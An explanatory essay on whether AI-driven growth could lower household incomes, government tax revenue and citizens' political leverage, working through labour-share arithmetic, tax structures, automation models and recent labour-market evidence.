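# Whether AI-driven growth could leave governments and citizens worse off, and how the public could share in its gains

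## What does it mean for growth to leave people or governments worse off?

AI may let an economy produce much more with the same number of workers, or with fewer. Growth has usually raised both household earnings and the tax that governments collect on them. Some economists now ask whether AI could break that connection. If machines take over paid work, income moves from wages to the owners of the machines, and most rich countries get a large part of their revenue from taxing wages. Firms and governments would also depend less on their citizens' work. Whether this should worry people depends partly on facts about the technology and partly on what "worse off" means, which writers on both sides often leave vague.

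### Three claims and three comparisons

AI-driven growth could leave people or governments worse off in three ways. Household incomes or welfare could fall. Governments could lose fiscal capacity, which is their ability to raise revenue and meet their commitments. Citizens could lose political leverage, which is the influence they have because rulers need their work, taxes, votes or compliance.

None of these implies the others. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union's economies when automation raises output by 12 per cent. Wages and tax receipts rise, but the government's deficit before interest payments widens by nearly one percentage point of value added (roughly, of GDP). The rise in wages depends on the assumption that investment flows in freely from abroad. With a fixed stock of capital, wages fall and the deficit still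 widens, though by less.

The opposite is just as possible. A government that taxed capital heavily, or owned much of it, could grow rich while wages shrank. People could also lose leverage while incomes and government budgets both held up. In a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource rather than taxes on its people's work, residents may receive generous payments and still have little to bargain with.

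Each claim also needs a baseline, and the debate often mixes up three: today, the future without AI, and the future that the same AI growth could have produced under different policies. For example, suppose a bookkeeper earns 40,000 euros a year and would earn 46,000 in ten years without AI (all figures are adjusted for inflation). With AI, demand for bookkeepers weakens and she earns 42,000 instead. If the country had taxed or shared the gains differently, the same growth would have left her with 50,000. She is 2,000 euros better off than today, 4,000 worse off than without AI, and 8,000 worse off than under the different policies. An optimist could say she is better off and a pessimist that she is worse off, and both would be right because they are using different baselines. In an ageing country where output would otherwise shrink, AI might instead leave people poorer than they are now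 but richer than they would have been without it.

The baselines require different evidence. Statistics can show whether people are poorer than before. Estimating what would have happened without AI requires a model, such as the one Bastani and colleagues use to compare an economy with more automation to the same economy with less. Estimating what growth could have delivered requires both a model and a judgment about which policies were feasible. Almost anyone would count as worse off by this last standard, because some other division of the gains would have given them more. Even so, this comparison matters most for choosing policy, because a government deciding how to tax or share the gains is choosing among possible outcomes of the same growth.

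### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, with most government services valued at what they cost to provide. It leaves out unpaid work and leisure, does not subtract damage to health or the environment, and does not measure how income is distributed.

Several of the gaps could be large for AI. GDP includes profits that belong to foreign owners. Ireland shows how far this can separate production from what a state collects. Its tax revenue fell from 27.7 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 21.7 per cent in 2024, a drop that the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) attributes largely to an exceptional jump in GDP in 2015. Much of that jump came from multinational companies moving assets onto Irish books. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has 38 mostly rich member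 countries.)

GDP also includes investment, whether or not households ever benefit from it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, describe a hypothetical later stage of AI in which the systems use a growing share of what they produce, in the form of data centres and power plants. Output would rise rapidly while people consumed little of it. Because GDP is a gross measure, it also doesn't subtract the value lost as equipment wears out, which is a sizeable omission when firms replace their computer chips every few years.

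GDP can also understate people's gains from AI. A free AI tutor or a cheap and accurate medical opinion can improve someone's life a great deal and add almost nothing to GDP. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, lists knowledge, convenience and opportunity among the gains that are hard to capture with conventional measures. So a household could be better off than its income suggests. However, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that gains that reach people as lower prices or free services escape taxation, so they don't help the treasury.

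### Wages, profits and the tax on each

Behind every unit of output stands somebody's income, and economists divide that income in two. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, together with the labour income of the self-employed. The capital share goes to the owners of assets such as firms, machines, land and software. The self-employed make the boundary fuzzy, since a plumber's earnings reward both her work and her van. Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues (2022), in *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation*, who compiled tax and income data for more than 150 countries, follow a common convention and count 70 per cent of such mixed income as labour:

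labour share = (employees' pay and benefits + 0.7 × mixed income) ÷ net output

Net output here means output after depreciation and before taxes such as VAT. Very roughly, labour receives 70 per cent of national income and capital 30.

An effective tax rate is the tax actually paid on income, after deductions, deferral and avoidance, as a share of that income. It can be far below the legal rate. If the law taxes capital gains at 20 per cent but exempts half of them, the effective rate is 10 per cent. Bachas and colleagues calculate the effective rate for a whole economy by dividing all taxes on labour by all labour income, and likewise for capital.

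Returns to capital can be divided into normal returns and economic rent. The normal return is the minimum an investor needs, given the risk, to make an investment, and rent is anything above that. If investors need 8 per cent a year to build a data centre and it earns 20 per cent, then 8 points are normal return and 12 are rent. A tax on only the rent does not change the decision to build, but a tax that also reduces the normal return may stop it. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits in AI as likely sources of rent. How much a government can collect without slowing growth therefore depends partly on how much of AI's profit is rent.

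### How rich countries finance themselves now

Tax revenue in OECD countries averaged 33.7 per cent of GDP in 2023 and, on provisional figures, a record 34.1 per cent in 2024. The OECD's breakdown for 2023, the latest year with final data for every member, gives each country equal weight.

| Tax | Share of tax revenue | Share of GDP | Tax base |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT and other consumption taxes | about 31% | 10.4% | Household spending |
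| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 8.8% | Mainly wages |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 8.2% | Mainly wages; also pensions, self-employment and capital income |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | 3.8% | Company profits |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | 1.7% | Land, buildings and other wealth |
| Other | 2.6% | about 0.8% | Mixed, including payroll taxes |

In practice, personal income tax is mostly a tax on work. The OECD (2025) broke down the tax's revenue by type of income in 29 countries. Wages were the largest source in every country and supplied more than 60 per cent of the revenue in 24. Capital income supplied less than 5 per cent in ten countries and no more than about 18 per cent in any. Adding social contributions to the income tax paid on wages suggests that work provides roughly 40 to 45 per cent of all tax revenue in a typical OECD country.

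Other estimates of labour's share of tax revenue are higher. The European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026) puts it at 51.5 per cent in the EU in 2024, against 26.8 per cent for consumption and 21.6 per cent for capital, though its labour category includes tax on pensions and benefits. Korinek and Lockwood, who also count retirement income as labour, estimate about three quarters for the United States federal government, which has no VAT. Exposure varies widely between countries. Social contributions alone bring in 45.5 per cent of revenue in Czechia, while Colombia collects 32.4 per cent of its revenue from taxes on company profits.

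Governments are not moving quickly away from taxing wages. The OECD's *Taxing Wages 2026* found that effective tax rates on an average single worker rose in most member countries in 2025, for the fourth year running. The average tax wedge, which is the total tax on a job minus any cash benefits, as a share of what the worker costs the employer, reached 35.1 per cent. In the Commission's view, governments that need revenue turn to labour because they can raise taxes on it in many ways without prohibitive political opposition. Even so, the share of EU tax revenue that comes from capital has risen slowly from 19.7 per cent in 2014, partly because of strong company profits.

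Governments tax labour more than capital partly because capital is more mobile. A company can move its profits or its next factory more easily than most workers can move their families, so countries compete to offer capital low rates. Another reason is the long-standing view among economists that taxes on capital discourage saving and investment. A good part of the gap also comes from the design of the welfare state. Social contributions are charged on wages but not on dividends, and they often entitle the worker to a pension or unemployment insurance. Capital income also has more exemptions. Bachas and colleagues cite an estimate that the US individual income tax covered 75 per cent of labour income in 2015 but only a third of capital income.

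The gap between taxes on labour and capital is less certain than the debate often assumes. The OECD's *The taxation of labour vs capital income* (2023) found that people on five times the average wage almost always pay less tax on dividends than on wages. Once it included the taxes that firms pay, the difference shrank, and in some countries it reversed. On the broadest measure, from Bachas and colleagues, the worldwide effective tax rate in the late 2010s was about 27 per cent on capital and about 25 per cent on labour.

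The figure for capital, however, includes taxes on property and wealth, which need not rise when an AI company's profits do. Corporate income tax came to about 18 per cent of company profits. When AI shifts income from wages to profits, the effect on revenue depends on how much tax was paid on those wages and how much will be paid on the new profits. Shareholders owe further tax if they receive dividends or sell their shares, so the effect varies with the country, the owner and how long the owner holds the shares.

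### The case for optimism

If tax rates stay the same and people produce, earn and spend more, tax revenue should rise. Zeytoon-Nejad describes a virtuous cycle in which AI enlarges the tax base (the income, spending or wealth that is taxed), and governments spend the proceeds on roads, schools, courts and research, which make private firms more productive still. He argues that earlier technological revolutions also brought disruption first and much larger gains in living standards later, but he offers no data on wages or revenue to support the parallel.

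As their economies grew, OECD members' average tax revenue rose from 24.9 per cent of GDP in 1965 to 33.7 per cent in 2023. Before the oil shock of 1973, strong and almost uninterrupted income growth let tax levels rise in every member country. Revenue kept rising after growth slowed, as European governments in particular raised more to pay for social security and contain their deficits. Because tax systems adapt, a forecast that holds today's rates fixed for decades will probably exaggerate the damage.

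The post-war record, however, is good evidence only that growth which raises wages also raises revenue, and much weaker evidence about growth that doesn't raise wages. Part of the increase in revenue came through fiscal drag, in which rising incomes carry people into higher income-tax brackets without any change in the law, and for most people a rising income meant a rising wage. Wages could grow along with output because past machines replaced some tasks but left people plenty of others. Transformative AI, meaning machines able to do almost all economically valuable work, might not leave people enough tasks for that to continue.

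Even with ordinary growth, tax revenue sometimes fails to keep up with GDP. In Colombia, Finland and Norway, nominal GDP rose in 2024 while tax revenue fell. In ten other OECD countries, tax revenue rose but fell as a share of GDP.

### From output to welfare

The optimistic view of growth depends on four steps, any of which can fail: output becomes income, income yields revenue, revenue pays for public spending, and that spending improves lives.

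Output becomes income for somebody, but perhaps not for the households we are concerned with. The income may go to people who already own a lot of capital or to shareholders abroad, or it may be reinvested in more machines. Wages may rise or fall, depending on how many tasks remain for people and how fast investment responds. Households with little income from wages or capital can still gain from cheaper goods, the only route from output to welfare that does not depend on who receives the income.

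The next two links form a budget, which Bastani and colleagues write as an identity. With every amount expressed as a share of value added:

deficit = public services − (labour tax rate × labour share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption) − other net revenue

If the tax rate is 35 per cent on labour income and 25 per cent on capital income, each percentage point of national income that moves from wages to capital adds 0.1 per cent of national income to the deficit. The loss is larger if profits leave the country untaxed. Higher wages elsewhere in the economy also make nurses and teachers more expensive to employ, and displaced workers may need support just as receipts weaken. A budget can therefore deteriorate even while revenue grows. In a 2026 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Kenneth Rogoff warns that governments might respond to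 a windfall by spending and borrowing even more, since rich countries could already have managed their finances better if their leaders had found it politically expedient.

Whether citizens benefit also depends on whom government spending serves. Rogoff observes that wealth is becoming more concentrated, more mobile and more politically powerful, which makes capital harder to tax. Wealthy people could also use that power to influence what governments buy. Governments currently have reasons to look after ordinary citizens, whose work runs the economy, whose taxes fund the state and whose votes choose its leaders. AI could make governments less dependent on citizens' work and taxes, so that only elections would still give them a strong reason to do so.

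## Can an economy grow while most of its people become poorer?

A country's total wages equal its output multiplied by the labour share, so growth can outweigh a falling share. Suppose a country produces 100 and its workers receive 70. Output then doubles to 200. If the labour share drops to 50 per cent, workers receive 100, which is 43 per cent more than before. At 35 per cent they receive 70 again. Below that, total wages fall. At 25 per cent workers receive 50, while the income of capital owners has risen from 30 to 150. The tipping point is

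break-even labour share = original labour share × (old output ÷ new output)

Most workers' wages can fall even when total wages rise. Suppose the original 70 in wages went to 100 workers earning 0.7 each. After output doubles, 20 of them earn 2 each and the other 80 earn 0.5 each. Total wages have risen to 80, but four in five workers are poorer.

Those 80 workers could make up the loss with dividends if they owned enough shares, but few people do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites estimates of the Gini coefficient for the United States, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Unless policy prevents it, a shift of income from wages to profits therefore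 mostly takes money from many people and gives it to a few.

### How automation can raise wages or lower them

Economists usually study automation by dividing work into tasks and asking which ones machines can do. At an insurer, for example, staff read claims, check them against the policy and negotiate with customers. If software takes over the reading, the people who did it must compete for the other tasks, which pushes wages down. But claims also become cheaper to process, so the insurer can cut its prices, sell more policies and hire more negotiators. Investors also buy more machines because there are more uses for them, and each remaining worker can then handle more claims. Wages rise if lower costs and new investment increase demand for workers by more than automating the task reduced it.

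*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. The model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do any task, but machines can do only those below a threshold, which rises as technology improves. The tasks are complements, so having a lot of one is of little use without the others.

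With one unit of labour, and tasks that substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the equations reduce to

output = 1 ÷ [b² ÷ K + (1 − b)²]

where b is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the number of machines. The formula holds until b reaches K ÷ (K + 1). From there on, output is simply K + 1 and the wage is 1. Some solutions:

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
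|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60% | 4 | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4 | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 70% | 8 | 6.6 | 3.93 | 60% |
| 80% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| All | 8 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 11% |

Early automation makes workers much better off, because machines take over many tasks and people can concentrate on the rest, but further automation can make them worse off. When automation goes from 60 to 70 per cent of tasks and nobody builds more machines, output grows by 18 per cent and wages fall by 22 per cent. If the number of machines doubles at the same time, wages rise by 54 per cent instead, even though labour's share of income slips from 64 to 60 per cent. At 80 per cent automation with four machines, wages have collapsed even though a fifth of all tasks still need a person, because people are so plentiful relative to those tasks that an extra worker is worth no more than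 an extra machine.

Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate four versions of it. In the first, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, and wages rise forever along with output. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) puts growth in that scenario at about 2 per cent a year. In two others, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Growth is up to about ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last, many tasks, perhaps office work, are automated in a burst, and the harder ones take much longer. Wages collapse at first and recover once investment catches up.

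The scenarios differ mainly in how many hard tasks there are, which nobody has measured. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) gives the best-known reason for thinking that hard tasks will protect workers. When machines make something abundant, its price falls, and people spend more of their income on whatever is still scarce. This is how farming shrank as a share of rich economies even as it became far more productive. Labour can therefore keep a substantial share of income while machines take over almost everything, as long as some essential tasks still need people. The table shows the same effect. With automation fixed at 70 per cent, doubling the number of machines raises the labour share from 42 to 60 per cent.

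This argument requires a supply of essential human tasks that never runs out. Korinek and Suh point out that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so there may be a hardest task, and machines may eventually learn to do it. Society could still reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests, and in the model wages keep growing if there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs". No one knows how many such jobs people would pay for. But if scarce natural resources, such as minerals, or other fixed inputs hold back growth, wages can collapse and the economy can stop growing as well.

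### Wages when machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where wages settle if AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. A worker earns at most what it would cost for computers to do the same job. If an hour of an accountant's work takes computing that rents for 30 dollars, no employer will pay more than 30 dollars for that hour. Wages stay above zero because computing power is scarce and has other uses. But computing power grows without limit while the number of people does not, so labour's share of income falls toward zero.

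Restrepo argues that the difficulty of a task won't protect workers if growth depends on that task. Some work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is a bottleneck, meaning that growth stalls without more of it. As the economy grows, this work becomes so valuable that automating it is worthwhile however much computing it takes. Other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay with people because the economy can grow without more of it. But wages for this work wouldn't keep rising indefinitely. If performers' pay rose above the cost of the computing that could do their work, computing would replace them.

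Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If that were worth more than their wages in the AI economy, moving them there would raise total output, and a competitive market would already have moved them.

Restrepo's theorem is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because the two results measure wages from different starting points. The theorem compares the AI economy with one that has no computing power. That baseline corresponds to the top row of the table, where the wage is 1. Full automation brings the wage back to 1, so workers who earned 2.56 along the way lose about 60 per cent of their pay. The theorem therefore does not rule out large pay cuts for workers whose current wages already depend on a great deal of machinery.

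The proof also covers only the sum of wages, so many individuals can lose. It assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, but people in a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for the land, energy and materials they need. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if these are scarce, but expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand their supply. He adds that wages and the returns to land and similar resources, combined, would still rise, though this helps workers only if they own some of those resources.

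Wages can also do much better than the basic version suggests. If AI also does scientific research, new technology makes both people and computers more productive. Restrepo's equations then imply that wages keep growing, though more slowly than output. For example, if computing power grows by 10 per cent a year and each doubling eventually raises the level of technology by about 41 per cent, wages grow by about 5 per cent a year and output by about 15 per cent. Wages would double roughly every 14 years while labour's share of income fell towards zero.

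These results describe a distant limit. Using an estimate from 2023, Restrepo calculates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second. He assumes a human brain can perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would have at least 8,000 times the capacity of those computers. The gap is shrinking as companies build data centres, and software may need much less computation than a brain to do the same job, so the ratio is a poor guide to when an economy might reach the limit.

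### Who could lose before then

Large groups of workers can become poorer long before machines can do everything. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build the AI. In the model, as AI improves, the wages of its builders rise faster than GDP. Pay rises in line with GDP for nurses, managers and others who use AI but do not compete with it. Workers whose tasks AI can take over, such as customer service staff and routine coders, become poorer in absolute terms, because they can earn no more than the price of the AI that does the same work, and that price keeps falling.

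The gap between the builders' wage and the replaced workers' wage grows quickly:

wage ratio = (constant × AI productivity)^(1 ÷ c)

where c is the builders' share of the cost of producing AI. If c is one half, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio. The number of people in each group does not affect it. Retraining therefore helps those who manage to switch, but it does not narrow the gap for those who can't. Whether a majority loses depends on how many people start out in jobs that AI can do, which the model takes as given.

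Under competition, all income in this model goes to workers of one kind or another, so the labour share never falls, even though many workers become poorer. Statistics on the labour share would not show this kind of loss.

Today's losses could also make later generations poorer. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) model machines that replace young, unskilled workers and raise the earnings of older, skilled ones. The young save out of their wages, so lower wages mean less investment in both capital and skills. The next generation starts with less of both and earns even less. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) reach a similar result for software. As code lasts longer, firms need fewer people to write new code, wages and savings fall, and the economy can end up smaller than it began. In both models, well-designed transfers between generations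 can prevent the decline.

Korinek and Suh's model avoids this spiral because a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it still has capital income to invest when wages fall. In the generational models, older people own the capital and spend it in retirement. The spiral weakens if companies reinvest their profits, rich families leave large bequests or foreigners invest. All three happen on a large scale, so I think permanent impoverishment through this route is possible but less likely than a long period in which most workers gain little.

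In Britain between 1760 and 1840, output per head rose while workers' share of income fell and real wages barely moved, a pattern the economic historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, notes that the median person born as the new technology took off finished working before it had benefited people like them. Overcrowding and pollution also kept life expectancy from improving much until the 1870s. This is good evidence that growth can fail to benefit most people for a lifetime, but weaker evidence that it makes them poorer, since wages stagnated rather than collapsed.

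### When incomes hold up and people are still worse off

GDP counts a product at its market price even if the product is harmful. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, illustrates how much this could matter with a survey of American college students by Bursztyn and colleagues. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they used the apps largely because others did, and would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

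The averages are 53 dollars of apparent value and 19 dollars of actual harm, or 36 cents of harm for every dollar of apparent value. If AI products of this kind added 2 per cent to GDP, welfare would fall by 2 × 0.36, or 0.72 per cent. But the inputs are uncertain. The 53 dollars is what users would demand to stop using the apps, which isn't spending counted in GDP. The 2 per cent is an assumption about how large such products might become, and students' views of two apps may be weak evidence about AI products in general. The calculation shows that GDP can rise while welfare falls, but it isn't a forecast.

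The distribution of income affects well-being even when total income rises. Stevenson reports that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries. The same percentage gain therefore helps rich and poor about equally, and an extra dollar helps the poor more. If the same relationship holds for the 100 workers whose total wages rose from 70 to 80 while four in five took a pay cut, their average well-being falls as much as if every worker had lost about 6 per cent of their pay.

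A sense of purpose has much less to do with income. People in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives have an important purpose, but the difference disappears once researchers account for religion. In Japanese data, people with higher incomes report slightly more *ikigai*, a sense of what makes life worth living, but volunteering and community ties matter much more. Higher incomes from AI could therefore make people more satisfied without replacing the purpose that many find in work.

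Work can have value beyond its pay. Hussam and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, some received a similar amount of cash without work, and a control group received neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66 per cent of those with jobs were willing to keep working without pay. They valued the work itself highly even though they were very poor.

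The result may not carry over to a rich society in which few people work. Refugees in the camps had little else to do, and a job may have set them apart from neighbours who had none. Stevenson cites research that lower-income workers in rich countries gain a sense of purpose when they retire. But retirees have a respected role, which unemployed people usually lack. How people would feel without work probably depends on what they do all day and how others see them, as well as on whether the public receives cash, services or jobs.

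### What the figures show so far

The labour share in American business outside farming was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

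On a broader measure, employees' pay was 49.6 per cent of all income generated in the economy. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 with that share below half. This measure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. Both figures are shares of gross income, so part of what seems to go to owners only pays to replace worn-out equipment.

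American workers' average pay is still rising. In the year to the third quarter, real hourly pay in business outside farming grew by 1.0 per cent, productivity by 2.1 per cent and hours worked by 0.2 per cent. Productivity also grew faster than pay in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Workers as a group are therefore getting a smaller share of a larger total, and earning slightly more. A 25 per cent rise in output per hour is enough to offset the whole decline in the labour share since 1960, and takes about ten years at the long-run growth rate of 2.2 per cent. These averages could hide losses for many workers.

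Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, objects that wages and salaries are only one component of national income. This is a fair objection to using the labour share as a measure of living standards, since households also receive pensions, dividends and benefits. But ownership of listed shares is so concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9, that rising profits add little to most households' incomes.

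There is little sign that AI caused the recent decline in the labour share. Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* that the business cycle and shifts of activity between industries have affected the share since the pandemic much as they did before. Audoly, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be falling across all industries. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the fall would probably be steepest in the industries that use it most. The economist Gregory Daco also argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

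Some evidence links AI to a lower labour share. Growiec and colleagues cite a study by Minniti and co-authors which found that the labour share fell in European regions as they developed more AI. AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anybody, because chip makers and cloud companies earn very large profits. National figures can't separate this effect from the replacement of workers, although the two have very different consequences for wages.

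Comparing workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI is a better test, and in 2025 it gave mixed results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to track employment after generative AI spread in late 2022. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

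Both findings could be right. Firms may stop hiring beginners before they cut anyone's pay or hours, and that would barely show up in a study of people who already have jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could also explain part of the American decline. Both studies mostly measure the effect of chatbots that help a person with a task, and were done too early to measure the effect of AI agents that can finish a day's work alone.

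## Would AI growth raise or lower tax revenue?

AI growth could easily raise the amount of tax governments collect while lowering tax revenue as a share of the economy. People who disagree about its effect on revenue are often using different measures.

Suppose output is 100, labour receives 60 per cent of it, and the government takes 30 per cent of labour income and 15 per cent of capital income. It collects 18 from labour and 6 from capital, or 24 in total. AI then raises output to 112 while the labour share falls to 55 per cent. Revenue rises to about 26 but falls from 24 to 23.25 per cent of output, because most of the extra income goes to capital, which is taxed at a lower rate.

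| | Before | After AI | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 112 | 112 |
| Labour share | 60% | 55% | 42.9% |
| Labour income | 60 | 61.6 | 48 |
| Capital income | 40 | 50.4 | 64 |
| Revenue | 24 | 26.0 | 24 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 23.25% | 21.4% |

The general rule is

revenue ÷ output = capital tax rate + (labour tax rate − capital tax rate) × labour share

This formula does not include growth, so revenue falls relative to output whenever the labour share falls and tax rates stay the same, however fast the economy grows.

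The labour share would have to drop much further for revenue to fall in money terms. As the last column shows, it would have to reach about 43 per cent before revenue returned to 24, and by then workers as a group would have lost a fifth of their pay. If output grew by more than 60 per cent, the tax on capital alone would bring in more than 24, so revenue would be higher than before even if wages fell to zero.

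These results assume that the government collects 15 per cent of the new capital income. If it collected only 5 per cent, revenue would start to fall in absolute terms at a labour share of 51 per cent.

Larger models show the same pattern. In the European simulations by Bastani and colleagues, automation raises tax receipts, but by less than it raises output. They also cite a model by Casas and Torres in which receipts fall relative to output. Both models keep tax rates fixed.

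### The most that taxes on work could raise

A government could respond to a shrinking labour share by taxing wages more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how far that could go. Their formula uses the capital share, α, and the responsiveness of labour supply, ε. If ε is 0.5, people work about 0.5 per cent less when their after-tax pay falls by 1 per cent. The derivation has five steps:

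1. Labour receives a share 1 − α of output, so a tax on wages at rate τ raises τ × (1 − α) × output.
2. Workers keep 1 − τ of their pay, so the amount they work is proportional to (1 − τ)^ε.
3. Machines keep running when people work less. A 1 per cent fall in labour therefore lowers output by only about (1 − α) per cent, which makes output proportional to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)).
4. Revenue is then proportional to τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)). A higher rate increases the first term and shrinks the second. The two effects balance where 1 ÷ τ = ε(1 − α) ÷ (1 − τ), which gives a revenue-maximising rate of 1 ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).
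5. Putting that rate into step 1 gives the ceiling:

maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

| Capital share | Ceiling if ε = 0.5 | Wage tax needed to reach it | Ceiling if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46% of output | 77% | 38% of output |
| 0.8 | 18% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 4.9% | 98% | 4.8% |

When capital's share of income is high, how people respond to taxes hardly matters, because there is little labour income to tax. OECD countries now collect very roughly 14 per cent of GDP from taxes on work. Raising that much with a capital share of 0.4 takes an average tax rate of about 23 per cent on labour income. With a share of 0.8 it would take 70 per cent, and with 0.95 even a 100 per cent rate would not raise enough.

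Practical ceilings are probably lower. The formula holds the stock of capital fixed, although investors might build less if people worked less. It also ignores people who hide income or emigrate. (Strictly, the ceiling is the share of output at the rate that raises the most money. An even higher rate would increase the share, but only because output would shrink faster than revenue.)

The ceiling applies to revenue as a share of output. Korinek and Lockwood note that labour earnings could rise or fall in absolute terms. If the economy were ten times larger, 4.9 per cent of its output would be worth as much as 49 per cent of today's. Whether that would be enough to fund public services would depend on how fast their cost grew.

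### A projection for the United States

*How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026), from the Budget Lab at Yale, applies current American tax law to several scenarios of AI growth and compares the resulting revenue with the Congressional Budget Office's baseline forecast. If AI adds only slowly to growth, federal revenue in 2030 barely changes, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. In the rapid scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 per cent a year while labour's share of income falls, and revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion (3.3 per cent) above the baseline.

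The shift towards capital cancels about half of the extra revenue that growth would bring if the capital and labour shares stayed at their 2026 levels. Even the full $216 billion is only about a tenth of the deficit that CBO expects for 2030.

Top tax rates do not explain why capital income yields so little tax. The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37 per cent. A company pays 21 per cent on its profits, and a wealthy shareholder pays up to 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains. Someone who bore both taxes in full would lose 39.8 per cent of the original profit, slightly more than the top rate on wages.

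But much capital income escapes one or both of these taxes, or is taxed late. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments shelter a lot of it. Companies can deduct the cost of new equipment from their profits. Shareholders owe no tax on a gain until they sell, so in the meantime they earn returns on money that would otherwise have gone to the government. If they never sell, the gain can escape income tax entirely. Suppose a woman buys shares for $10,000 and dies when they are worth $100,000. Under a rule known as stepped-up basis, her heirs can sell them at that price and pay no income tax on the $90,000 gain.

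Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that capital income from AI would be taxed at an average of about 15 per cent. For new investments that earn only a normal return, they use 10 per cent, a rough average of CBO's rates of about 6 per cent for equipment and 21 per cent for buildings. For economic rents and income from existing assets, they combine the 21 per cent corporate tax with an effective capital gains rate of 9 per cent, which gives 28 per cent. They assume that AI's capital income is split evenly between the two, for an average of 19 per cent, and reduce this to 15 per cent to allow for evasion. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 per cent of their income in federal tax.

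The 15 per cent estimate depends on several rough guesses, especially the even split. With the same allowance for evasion, the rate would be about 8 per cent if all the income were normal returns on new investment, and about 22 per cent if it all came from rents and existing assets. AI companies with monopoly profits would therefore pay considerably more tax per dollar of income than companies in a competitive industry.

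Dynan and colleagues also look 30 years ahead. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy, GDP ends up 16 per cent larger than it otherwise would be. If everyone's income rises by the same proportion, revenue grows only slightly faster than GDP. The difference, about 0.14 per cent of GDP, comes from fiscal drag.

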